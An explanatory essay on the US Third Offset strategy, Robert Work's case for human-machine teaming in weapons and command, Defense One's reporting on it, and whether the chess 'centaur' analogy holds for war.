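# Defense One's coverage of the Third Offset strategy and Robert Work's case for human-machine teaming

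## What was the Third Offset, and what kind of publication is Defense One?

The Third Offset was an effort by the US Department of Defense, from 2014 to 2017, to regain a military lead its leaders feared they were losing to China and Russia. Its main author was Robert Work, a retired Marine colonel who was then deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-highest official. Work wanted to bring artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems, which can carry out a task without further human direction, into the networks that find and strike targets. He came to argue that the advantage would come from pairing these machines with people. Defense One, a Washington news site about the future of defense, reported on the effort from its first week and gave Work a platform to explain it.

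### The two Cold War offsets

An offset strategy is a long-term plan to make up for an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers, with a different advantage, usually in technology and how forces use it. Work pointed to two American precedents. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops as the United States and its key allies. President Dwight Eisenhower thought matching them would cripple the American economy, so he threatened massive nuclear retaliation instead, which let him keep a smaller force in Europe. The threat grew less believable as the Soviets built up their own nuclear arsenal.

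The second case began in the mid-1970s and took shape under Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry. They funded precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. These gave outnumbered NATO forces a hope of hitting the Soviet second echelon, the troops waiting behind the front, before it joined the battle. The U.S. Army rewrote its doctrine to match.

It is unclear how much these precedents prove. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's history office, point out that nobody in Eisenhower's day spoke of a "First Offset" and that no Soviet invasion ever tested either offset. The quick defeat of Iraq in 1991 seemed to show that the second had worked, but several scholars have objected that Iraq's army was far weaker than the enemy the Pentagon had in mind when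 it bought the weapons. This doesn't seem to have troubled Work's circle. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who worked with him, told the RAND researchers that Work wanted to inspire people and that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped. He had picked up the term "offset" from an online video of January 2014, in which Paul Kaminski, a leading figure in the development of stealth, described how the United States had twice used technology to cancel out Soviet advantages.

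### Parity and the "away game"

Work's case started from the United States losing its monopoly on battle networks built around guided weapons, which for a long time no other country could afford. A battle network is the linked sensors, command systems and weapons that a military uses to find, decide on and strike targets. Greg Grant, Work's former special assistant, explained this reasoning to Octavian Manea in *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025). China and Russia studied the 1991 war and spent the next decades learning to fire guided weapons as densely, as far and as accurately as the Americans could, which brought them to parity, or close enough to it to worry Work.

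Parity was dangerous for the United States because a war over Taiwan or the Baltic states would be, in Grant's phrase, "an away game." China could mass its whole military next to its own coast, while American forces would have to cross the Pacific and fight from a limited number of crowded airfields and ports. American forces had also relied since the Second World War on winning control of the air first, and Chinese missiles now threatened the airfields and aircraft carriers they would need to do that.

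Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel said in November 2014 that tight budgets would probably keep the Pentagon from enlarging the force or simply outspending its rivals, as Nextgov reported in *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'*. If the United States was going to be outnumbered where the fighting happened and could not solve that by spending more, it needed better weapons and better ways of using them. Grant likened this to the position of the US Army in the 1970s, when it adopted "fight outnumbered and win" as its motto.

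The premise of near-parity was a judgment by American defense planners. Gentile and colleagues say they did not examine whether intelligence assessments agreed with it.

### From Hagel's speech to Work's departure

Work became deputy secretary on 1 May 2014, after a year running the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By August he was publicly calling for a third offset strategy, as CNAS noted in *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* (2014). On 15 November Hagel signed a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative. He presented the initiative in a speech at the Reagan Library in California, where he said he expected it to develop into a third offset. Nine days later President Barack Obama announced Hagel's resignation. Analysts expected the project to survive him, according to CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue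 at Pentagon* (2014), because it had been Work's idea.

The effort survived under Ashton Carter, who became defense secretary on 17 February 2015. He needed little persuading because, as deputy secretary in 2012, he had set up an office to find ways to counter new Chinese weapons quickly. He kept Work and continued the effort until the Obama administration ended in January 2017. Work stayed on under James Mattis, President Donald Trump's first defense secretary, and left on 14 July 2017.

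The Pentagon pursued the Third Offset mainly through the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which Work led with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The panel met every quarter, usually with 15 to 20 people from the armed services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies. It assigned tasks, coordinated projects that would otherwise have run separately, and supervised a few demonstrations, including the AI project Maven. A working group of colonels and civilians of similar rank, nicknamed the Breakfast Club, met twice a month at 8:30 a.m. to prepare the panel's agenda.

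Many of the senior officers and officials were sceptical at first. They had seen earlier campaigns for military "transformation" and thought they could wait this one out. The services also suspected that money for new technology would mean fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Gentile and colleagues report that attitudes improved over time, but they relied heavily on interviews with participants, who have reason to remember it that way.

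### How a search for technology became a bet on AI

AI barely featured at the launch. Hagel's speech named robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing. Breaking Defense (2014), a rival of Defense One, imagined Pentagon staff agonizing over every word of that list. According to Defense Daily, Work was still saying four days later that part of the job would be "to try to identify the key technologies".

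Two studies were meant to do the identifying. One was the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, named after a 1970s program that Work regarded as a driving force of the second offset. Hagel wanted it to bring in people from inside and outside government and work out from scratch what the department should develop over the next three to five years and beyond. Work later said he thought of "Third Offset" as shorthand for this program. Its results are hard to trace because much of its work is classified.

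The other study came from the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon. In its 2015 summer study on autonomy, published in June 2016, the board concluded that autonomous technology could ease many of the military's operational problems. It recommended ways to adopt the technology faster, including closer contact with researchers outside the usual defense circle. Gentile and colleagues credit this study with convincing Work that autonomy would be a key component of an offset, perhaps the key one. AI mattered because it would let autonomous systems function in high-end combat and could speed up surveillance, targeting and command.

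The board's study probably gave technical backing to a preference Work already had. In January 2014, before he took office, he and Shawn Brimley of CNAS had published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, and in April 2015 The Washington Times (2015) was already reporting his view that the strategy would rely heavily on autonomous systems. By December 2015 he had developed that preference into a list of five points, which began with autonomous "deep learning" machines, according to MITRE's summary in *Third Offset Strategy*. A year later Work called AI and autonomy in the battle network "the most important thing we can do first", according to Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset foster innovation for the force*.

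Some leaders of the Third Offset, and at times Work himself, cared less about which technologies prevailed than about finding new ways to fight with them.

### The objection that it was no strategy

Critics doubted from the start that the Third Offset was a strategy. Ten days after the launch, James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called Hagel's speech "a rambling disappointment". Carafano's *The Third Offset* (2014) is subtitled *The "Fairy Dust" Strategy*. Mattis made the point more gently. In October 2017 General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled Mattis telling him that the Third Offset was a way to get new capabilities, on which one could then build strategies.

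In November 2025, Grant described the Third Offset as "a competitive strategy, not a military strategy." A military strategy sets out how commanders will use their forces to win a war. A competitive strategy, as Grant uses the term, organizes a defense department for a long contest with a particular rival and bases research and purchasing decisions on that rival's strengths. In the Cold War version, Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's long-range assessment office, also wanted to steer the Soviet Union into spending money it could not spare.

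This answers Mattis well enough, since the two men are describing much the same thing. It is a weaker answer to Hasik (2018), who argued in *Beyond the Third Offset* that the effort remained substantially a technology strategy, built on autonomy and AI, and that the United States might not keep a lasting lead in either. That doubt about a lasting lead applies to a competitive strategy too. The second offset used technology that the Soviets did not have and might not have been able to afford. By 2014, most of the innovation the Pentagon wanted came from commercial companies that sold worldwide and bought parts from China. One official told the RAND researchers that pulling ahead was nearly impossible "if the Chinese were in the car with us".

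Grant accepts that the focus was mainly technological and asks what other advantage the critics would have relied on. The question is fair, but it shows only that the United States needed an advantage, not that AI could provide one.

### Defense One's readers, owners and income

Atlantic Media, then the publisher of *The Atlantic*, launched Defense One in mid-2013 as an offshoot of its trade magazine *Government Executive*. The newsroom began with three people and had grown to eight when Digiday published *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*, a few months after Hagel's speech. At that point the site claimed more than 600,000 visitors a month. The makeup of the audience mattered more than its size. The company said in GovExec's *Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney Join* (2021) that 77 percent of the site's audience came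 from the executive branch, Congress and the military.

Advertisers pay to reach that audience. By early 2015 they included Northrop Grumman, a large weapons maker, and the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The site also sold sponsored content and relied heavily on live events. The published agenda of the Defense One Summit of November 2014 lists main-stage interviews with generals and officials alongside separate sessions "produced by" PwC, Ernst & Young and Monster Government Solutions, and a closing reception that PwC paid for. In March 2020 Atlantic Media's owner, David Bradley, sold control of the parent company, now called GovExec, to the private equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners, but stayed on as an investor and board member. According to GovExec's announcement, *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020), the company's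 partners included more than 200 large contractors.

So Defense One writes largely for the officials it covers, and takes money from firms with a stake in what those officials buy. These ties are relevant to its coverage of a Pentagon plan to buy new technology, though they are normal in the defense trade press and are not evidence that advertisers shaped any particular article.

The Defense One reporters who matter most for the Third Offset are Patrick Tucker and Marcus Weisgerber. Tucker was technology editor in 2014 and is still listed on the staff as science and technology editor. Weisgerber, who came from the trade paper *Defense News*, covered the business side and Pentagon spending until January 2024, when he said goodbye to readers in *I'm terrible at goodbyes* (2024).

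Their news reports are separate from the site's "Ideas" pages, which carry opinion. In its *Writers' Guidelines*, Defense One asks outside contributors for 800 to 1,000 words that make a fresh argument and end in recommendations for defense leaders. It pays freelancers only for reported articles. Some of the contributors are officials or former commanders with a policy to promote. Kevin Baron, the founding editor, tells a story in GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023) about General John Allen, who had written a piece urging the destruction of the Islamic State. Allen told Baron that when Obama asked him what to do about the group, he handed the president a printout. Live interviews are a third format, in which a reporter asks the questions and the claims are the guest's own.

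### How Defense One first described the strategy

Defense One reported on the launch within days of Hagel's speech. In *The Pentagon's New Offset Strategy Includes Robots*, Tucker (2014) quoted Hagel's whole list of technologies but concentrated on robotics and autonomy. Tucker called the speech the clearest sign yet that the Pentagon was "rekindling its romance with drones", after funding had fallen from $5.7 billion for uncrewed aircraft in 2013 to $2.4 billion for drones in the 2015 budget. He expected the trend to reverse, but thought the larger gains would come from autonomy, because cheaper hardware and better machine learning meant that small sums for research could produce much smarter armed robots.

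Tucker's Defense One article referred to "other foes or nations", and China and Russia came up only indirectly, in Hagel's remarks about Ukraine and the South China Sea. Nextgov's report on the same speech mentioned both countries in its opening line. Defense One's readers would have learned much more about what the Pentagon wanted to buy than about the parity problem that was supposed to justify it.

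Tucker relied on Ben FitzGerald for the history of offsets and introduced him as a "national security scholar". FitzGerald was a director at CNAS, the think tank that Work had led until that spring. FitzGerald and Brimley (2014) disclosed the connection when they commented on the speech in *Press Note*, but Tucker did not mention it in his article. He did mention that Work would speak at the Defense One Summit that Wednesday, where Weisgerber was to interview him for half an hour.

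Tucker also did not write about people and machines working as a team. He wrote that a more autonomous aircraft would make more of its decisions with little or no guidance, and he described the benefit as needing fewer people to manage it.

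## What did Defense One report Work as promising?

Human-machine teaming, which Tucker did not mention in 2014, became the center of Work's case within a year. In September 2015 Work told an audience in London that the strategy would be "based on increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming", as Defense News reported. Two months later, at the Reagan Library, he called this pairing "the big idea", according to the transcript in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*.

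Defense One was slower to cover the idea. Work spoke at the site's summit that November, and Defense One's *Work: 'The Age of Everything Is the Era of Grand Strategy'* (2015) covered his views on Russia, China, cyber attack and the budget, but not teaming. Two later articles on the site dealt with the idea more directly. Tucker wrote the first, about a speech Work gave to CNAS on 14 December 2015. The second covers a talk at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, in May 2016. Neither lists the five technologies that Work said would make up the strategy, so readers had to go to the speeches to learn what he was offering.

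### The five building blocks

Work explained the five at greatest length in the CNAS speech, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015).

- Learning machines would do jobs that are too fast or too large for people. One of Work's examples was electronic warfare. When a US jet met an unfamiliar enemy signal, the pilot had to fly home, specialists studied the signal, and a countermeasure might follow some time later. Two programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aimed to have software work out a response during the same flight.
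- Human-machine collaboration meant a computer helping a person to decide. Work pointed to the F-35 fighter, whose computers process information from all around the aircraft and show the result inside the pilot's helmet. He also drew an analogy with chess.
- Assisted human operations would give individual soldiers wearable electronics, "combat apps", displays in front of their eyes and perhaps exoskeletons. Work kept this apart from "enhanced" operations, such as genetically modifying soldiers to go 48 hours without sleep. He said the United States was not pursuing that, in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016).
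- Human-machine combat teaming meant crewed and uncrewed vehicles fighting together. The Army had designed its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to operate as a pair. Work wanted to get from several operators per drone to one commander directing a whole swarm.
- Networked weapons would have to keep working under cyber and electronic attack. The Pentagon was modifying an existing guided bomb, the Small Diameter Bomb, so that it could operate without GPS.

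Several of these examples already existed in 2015, but the network that would connect them was new. Work described how it might function in an attack on a group of warships. Seven missiles fly toward the ships. One climbs above the rest, observes how the ships defend themselves and sends back anything it does not recognize. A learning machine proposes a response, the human commander adjusts the plan, and the next seven missiles receive new software before they launch. Work admitted that many people in the department doubted anyone could perfect such a network or protect it from attack. He expected the 2017 budget to include roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test his "hypothesis on these five components."

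### "Autonomous" or "semi-autonomous" weapons

Accounts of the fifth block differ on whether the weapons are autonomous or semi-autonomous. In *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Navy captain Sadler (2016) listed "network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons", while others have "autonomous weapons". The discrepancy goes back to Work, who in the CNAS speech said "semi-autonomous" when he introduced the block and "autonomous" when he summed up a few minutes later. At the Reagan Library he had said only "autonomous", and at Brookings a year later he said "better autonomous weapons".

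The word matters because Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, and most such weapons need extra approval from senior officials. The word therefore indicates whether a person picks the target, and Work was promising that people would stay in charge of that choice.

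Work gave his clearest explanation at Brookings, using an example from the Pacific war. An American air commander sent pilots to look for the Japanese fleet with orders to attack a carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on. "That's exactly what we'll tell autonomous machines," Work said. He counted this as human control because people would choose the kinds of target and set the priorities. But the weapon would still find the particular ship and identify it as a carrier, so it could satisfy Work's idea of control and quite possibly still be an autonomous weapon under the directive. Defense One's readers had no way to see this problem, since neither article mentions the fifth block.

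### Tucker's article on "killer robots"

Tucker reported the CNAS speech in Defense One's *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots* on the day Work gave it. He opened by describing the Pentagon as "rushing to keep up" with Russia and China on highly autonomous robots, which goes further than the speech. Work said that adversaries were "already contemplating this move" and spent a few lines on their robots, but his long talk was mostly about deterrence and American plans.

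The most alarming of those lines was a quotation from General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff. Work said Gerasimov had "recently" predicted that a fully robotic unit, "capable of independently conducting military operations", might be possible in the near future. Sadler traces the remark to an article of 27 February 2013, almost three years before the speech. Gerasimov was forecasting that battlefields in general would fill with "walking, crawling, jumping, and flying robots". Work took this to mean that Russia was preparing to fight on a roboticized battlefield, but the line under Defense One's headline reported him as saying that Russia was preparing "all-robot fighting units". Tucker repeated "recently" without giving the date.

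He then added three examples that are not in the speech:

- An executive at the Russian company that makes the T-14 Armata tank had said it was "gradually moving away from crewed machines" and would show prototypes within two years.
- Russia's missile forces had announced in March 2014 that they would put armed sentry robots at five missile sites, able to select and destroy targets with no human involved.
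- The Harbin Institute of Technology in China had shown ground robots that could carry rifles, grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons.

This reporting was useful and gave readers more information than Work had. But only one of its examples, the sentry robots, involves a machine choosing whom to shoot, and those were still a plan. An uncrewed tank may still have a driver and gunner operating it by radio, and we can't tell from the weapons on the Chinese robots who decides to fire them.

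Tucker reported that the American approach would be "more human reliant" than the Russian or Chinese one, but he did not explain how, because he left out the building blocks and the phrase "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". Work had called this the theme that came up "over and over and over again" in the Pentagon's studies. Tucker also quoted the Defense Science Board's belief that AI had reached "an inflection point" but omitted Work's admission that "we are unable to scientifically prove it". The article therefore mainly describes a threat and presents the American response only as a preference for relying on people.

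### Gill Pratt's warning

Tucker ended by citing Gill Pratt, a roboticist who had run DARPA's contest for disaster-response robots. Pratt had told Defense One that for some years humans would be better than machines at deciding whether to fire, and that the risk of a machine making a military situation much worse by mistake "outweighs the benefit".

The original interview, Defense One's *Here’s What The Military’s Top Roboticist Is Afraid Of* (2015), gives a more qualified version of the warning. Asked what he would tell the Russian government if it wanted advice on autonomous armed robots, Pratt limited the warning to "situations of human time scales" and added that in some cases "you have no choice". His example was the Phalanx, a gun that has defended ships against missiles for decades. It measures an incoming object's size and speed and fires if the object is too small and too fast to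 have a person inside. Pratt also thought that machines might reduce wartime errors, since frightened people make many, and he opposed the ban on autonomous weapons that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others had called for that summer.

Tucker wrote that Work's view of authoritarian states "echoes, somewhat" Pratt's concerns. The overlap is small, because Work was predicting what certain governments would do, while Pratt was judging whether people or machines make fewer bad decisions. Pratt could be right regardless of what Russia and China chose to build. Pratt did come closer to Work's view in a remark Tucker did not use, when he told Defense One that his greater worry was a country less troubled than the United States by a weapon's mistakes.

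### Do authoritarian states prefer full automation?

Work predicted that regimes that distrust people and see them as the weak link "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He called this a hypothesis, then asked "Why do I know that?" and cited the Soviet "reconnaissance strike complex", a scheme for linking sensors to long-range weapons, which he said the Soviets had intended to automate completely.

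This one precedent is weak evidence, because it was a Soviet conception from the Cold War and Work cited no document for it. Even if he described it correctly, distrust of soldiers is only one possible reason for automating. Speed is another, and it applies to democracies too. In the same speech, in a passage Tucker left out, Work described Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and "essentially takes over" the decision about which to shoot down. At Brookings, Work added that the US Navy's Aegis combat system had had an automatic mode since 1986, for cases where 60 missiles arrive at once. "So you hit the I believe button," he said. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he used the same phrase to describe the Soviet system, a kind of system he said the United States was not seeking. Work distinguished the American cases as narrow and defensive.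 That difference is real, but both sides already accept some automation, so the dispute is over how far to extend it.

Later evidence on Russia partly supports Work's prediction. According to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, the Russian military wants uncrewed systems more to replace soldiers than to support them, and Russian leaders might endorse fully autonomous systems if these became feasible. But RAND describes different motives: cheap combat power, fewer casualties and less dependence on manpower, all of which a government could want without distrusting its troops.

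The robots Russia fielded also lagged well behind Gerasimov's forecast. The Uran-6, a mine-clearing robot, moves at up to five kilometers an hour while a person controls it from up to a kilometer away, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Is Russia on the Doorstep of the Seventh Military Revolution?*. It is far from an independent robotic unit, although a mine-clearer is weak evidence of who would decide to fire a weapon.

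Work offered even less on China. He said it was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, but so was the United States, and neither he nor Tucker gave evidence of how much Chinese commanders trusted their own people.

Work also made a second prediction, which Tucker did not report. If authoritarian states copied the American approach, they would have to give their troops more initiative, and he thought this would make their armed forces more democratic and perhaps help the United States in the long run. At the Reagan Library he called this "the value proposition". Together, the two predictions are hard to prove wrong. If Russia and China automated everything, Work was right about authoritarian regimes, and if they chose teaming instead, he could say the competition was changing them. He did tell the CNAS audience that it would be "a problem" if rivals became better than the Americans at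 empowering junior leaders. By December 2016, at Brookings, he was saying only that authoritarian regimes "may gravitate" toward more delegation to machines.

If Work was right about authoritarian states, the American promise to keep humans in charge was under pressure from the start. According to *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), he said in March 2016 that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and hinted that American restraint could change as a result.

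### The May 2016 article

The second article, Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, probably first ran in *Defense Systems*, a trade magazine that had a different owner in 2016 and later joined Defense One's parent company. It now appears in a section of Defense One's site named after the magazine. A Pentagon information center reposted the text as DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), dated 12 May, with the original publisher's name left blank. The article is therefore poor evidence of what Defense One's newsroom thought worth covering at the time.

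Defense One's report gives the plainest statement of the idea. Work said that advances in AI and autonomy would lead to "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". He defined collaboration as a computer using its "tactical acuity" to help a person make better decisions, and combat teaming as "using manned and unmanned platforms". The second definition is too loose to be much help, since any air force that flies drones alongside crewed aircraft would meet it. In the CNAS speech, Work had at least specified that the two kinds of platform must carry out "cooperative operations".

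Work compared the moment to the years between the world wars. Everyone had radios and airplanes, he said, but only the Germans combined them into Blitzkrieg, and the other armies then copied it so well that "by 1944 we were out Blitzkrieging the Germans." The comparison supports his view that organization matters more than invention. It also suggests that the benefit might be brief, because Germany lost its lead within a few years. Work had cautioned at CNAS that "we shouldn't count on a lasting advantage", but the May article doesn't include that caution.

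The least convincing claim is Work's description of the "little green men", the Russian soldiers without insignia who appeared in Crimea in 2014, as "a learning machine, big data analytics problem". The reporter followed this with a congressman's complaint that American intelligence had failed to predict the Putin government's plans and intentions, as if such analysis would fix that failure.

Work had explained what he meant a few days earlier in Brussels, in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*. A Silicon Valley algorithm had searched millions of social media posts about MH17, the airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. It assembled pictures of a Russian missile battery near the scene, a smoke trail from the same spot, and a battery with the same serial number crossing into Russia. Reconstructing an event this way is impressive, but working out what a government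 intends to do next is much harder, and Work's example does not show that a machine can do it.

The article closes with Work's assurance that the Pentagon was not building Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He thought "more in terms of Ironman", a man in a powered suit whose software makes him stronger while he stays in control. The setting partly explains these references, since the Atlantic Council's *2016 Global Strategy Forum* (2016) had billed the talk as being about the Third Offset "and how artists can help with it". Work ran through half a dozen science fiction stories. One of his favorites, according to Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* (2016), was a series about Bolos, giant robot tanks that think for themselves and are loyal to their human officers. He held up that loyalty as a model for real AI, although a Bolo is much closer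 to an autonomous weapon than Iron Man's suit is.

Work told the Atlantic Council that the human would be in control "in all matters". In Brussels he had been just as absolute about lethal force ("period. End of story") but had then made an exception for missile defense, where a person decides to switch the system on and the machine does the rest. The May article did not mention the exception or quote anyone who doubted the promise. It also left out a remark reported by Breaking Defense, in which Work said he did not believe "the commander who listens to the machine all the time" would be the best one and that he wanted officers trained to trust their own judgment. Sydney Freedberg of Breaking Defense pressed him on this at Brookings that December, citing drivers who follow their GPS into lakes. Work replied that he would choose commanders who treat the machine's advice as options to consider,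 and that the department still had to work out how much testing it needed before trusting the computer.

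## Does the centaur idea hold up?

Work was confident that a person advised by a machine would outperform either one alone, partly because of what had happened in chess. In a speech at the Reagan Library on 7 November 2015, he reminded his audience that IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. He thought "a bigger deal" had come in 2005, when two amateurs with three personal computers won a $20,000 tournament against supercomputers and grandmasters. The best-known report of the speech, Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, explained that chess players call such a pairing a "centaur", after the mythical creature that is half man and half horse. Work does not use the word in any of his remarks in that article.

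Defense One seems to have printed "centaur" only once, in autumn 2016, when it quoted a researcher who thought militaries were building something else.

The analogy supports Work's plan only if a person and a computer together play better chess than a computer alone, war resembles chess in the ways that matter, and the person has enough time to contribute in a battle.

### Do people still add anything in chess?

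The 2005 result is weaker evidence than Work made it sound. The grandmasters in the tournament had computers too, so it mostly set centaurs against one another. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their machines to look deeply into positions. According to an article on "Kasparov's Law" in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, he concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. That is a good reason to train people to use computers well, but it gives less support to the claim Work needed to establish, that adding a person improves a computer.

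Two days after Work's speech, Paul Scharre, who ran a future warfare program that Work had founded at CNAS, went further. He told reporters, in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), that people paired with machines already played the strongest chess and would prove strongest in battle too.

The claim about chess was defensible then. Correspondence chess is the best place to check it, since players have days for each move and may use any software. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the new world champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, had won four games in the final, drawn twelve and lost none. Ljubicic said the trick was to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent." Even so, 87 percent of the games in the final were draws.

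Jon Edwards, a later champion, gives an example of a good idea from his 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion. He played a twelfth move that both people and computers had overlooked, because on a shallow search it seemed to lose a piece. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) writes that "everything has changed" since the arrival of chess programs built on neural networks. A person's main remaining hope may be slow maneuvering, with a plan too long for the computer to see. Edwards tried this in the world final, but it took 37 moves to induce one pawn advance, and the rest of the plan would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules.

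Edwards won that championship with two wins and 14 draws. One came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). The other 120 games in the final produced one ordinary win.

Draws don't prove that the people were useless, because if perfect play leads to a draw, a person could contribute a lot and still only draw. A proper test would match a program running alone against the same program with a person in charge, and the correspondence finals don't do that. But Edwards, who had every reason to believe in his own contribution, describes it as nearly gone. Lohn (2020) had already concluded in *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War* that computers alone played the best chess. He wrote it in response to a call for essays from a national commission on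 AI that Work co-chaired.

The chess claim was plausible in 2015 but probably out of date within about seven years. It still appears in military writing. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, for example, calls chess a helpful analogy and says cooperation produces a better game than either partner could play alone.

### How far does war resemble chess?

In chess, both sides see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practice against itself as often as needed. In war, commanders see only part of the battlefield, face enemies who deceive them, and have few past wars to learn from. Work made a similar point in the same speech, saying that automated systems rely on "old data" while American forces faced "a thinking adversary that is changing strategies all the time."

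This gives people a better chance of remaining useful in war than in chess. It also makes chess poor evidence for Work's plan. Someone who cites the 2005 tournament as a guide to combat can't dismiss what happened to chess afterward by saying that war is different.

Lohn drew a less comfortable lesson from chess, which is that computers seem to help the weaker side. Black starts at a disadvantage because it moves second, but computer analysis has found playable moves that experts had dismissed. Fabiano Caruana, playing Black in the 2018 world championship, used one on his tenth move. Magnus Carlsen, without a computer at the board, realized that he was facing moves Caruana had prepared with computers. He later passed up a promising continuation because he feared Caruana was still following that preparation.

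Lohn imagines American forces in Carlsen's position, cut off from their AI by jamming while the enemy still has its own. Any odd enemy move might seem to come from superior calculation, and American commanders might respond with extreme caution or with something deliberately strange. This is conjecture from one match, and Lohn admits that nobody knows exactly why draws have become so common in top-level chess. But the Third Offset was supposed to preserve an American lead, so a technology that favors the underdog would suit it poorly.

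### Scharre's "false choice"

Scharre has a better argument, which doesn't depend on chess. He argues that debates about autonomous weapons present a false choice between a person and a machine, when a designer can divide the job between them. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) summarize the case in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* before attacking it. Machines handle large amounts of data, react quickly and strike precisely, while people cope better with the unexpected and with moral judgments.

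Scharre's example is a gun that the US military uses to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The gun can find and destroy targets on its own using radar and a computer, but American doctrine requires an operator to authorize each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre wants the operator there because automated systems are "brittle," meaning they follow their instructions even when the situation no longer fits them, much as an alarm clock set for p.m. fails to go off in the morning. Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea* describes the person in Scharre's scheme as a fail-safe and moral compass.

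This is stronger than the chess argument because the person doesn't have to be better than the machine on average, as long as the two make different mistakes. But the operator must also know enough to notice the machine's mistake and have time to act.

The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke accept that people and machines will fight in teams but doubt that people will lead the teams. They expect "minotaurs", with a machine's head on a human body, because AI has advanced faster than robotics. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides what to ship and where to find it, and people fetch and pack. Similarly, AI on a warship might choose the route and rank the targets while sailors load weapons and repair engines. Sparrow and Henschke add that commanders may have a moral duty to accept machine direction if it prevents friendly fire.

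The argument is most convincing on land and at sea, where robots struggle with mud, stairs and machinery. Work drew many of his examples from aircraft, which machines can already fly well. Still, a minotaur would fit any loose definition of "human-machine teaming", even though it reverses the Iron Man arrangement that Work promised.

### The 2016 survey of weapons

Defense One's only use of "centaur" came from Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford who had built a database of 284 weapon systems. The site covered her study in autumn 2016 under a headline that AI was replacing human decision making more than augmenting it. The full article survives in The Fiscal Times as *Is Artificial Intelligence Gaining the Upper Hand in the US Military?*. Roff wrote that, despite the Pentagon's calls for "centaur warfighting", militaries were fielding autonomous capabilities in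 place of people "rather than with them."

Defense One attributed the report to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of AI. The institute funded the study with a grant, but Arizona State's Global Security Initiative produced it, as Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* reported.

Roff took the five largest arms-exporting countries (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France) and listed deployed weapons from their main manufacturers. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, explains that Roff then checked each weapon for about 20 capabilities, generally recording only whether it had them. Roff combined these into three indices, each a weighted sum with a maximum of 1:

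- Self-mobility covers moving, navigating, homing in on a target and staying in an area.
- Self-direction covers finding, identifying and ranking targets.
- Self-determination covers deciding to engage, setting or changing goals, sharing information with other systems and learning.

Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination capabilities. This doesn't fit Defense One's headline well, because self-determination is the index that includes the decision to attack. The most common feature in the database was homing, which is decades old and replaces a person mainly in steering. Roff had better evidence for the headline in weapons that loiter over an area, compare sensor data with a library of target images and wait for a match. Few deployed systems could do this, but the capability was common among those in development.

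The study had other limits. Roff relied on public information, and the slides in Roff and Moyes's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (2017) describe the scores as a way to show trends and relative differences. The five countries did not include Israel, even though Roff named it as a state whose autonomous weapons might destabilize its region. Defense One applied the finding to "the U.S. military" without giving a separate American figure. Most importantly, the main variables list what the weapon can do. With the possible exception of a graded score for fire control, they don't record what a person does alongside it, or whether the two do better together. A database of weapons also leaves out most of what Work called human-machine collaboration, such as software that helps an analyst or a commander decide.

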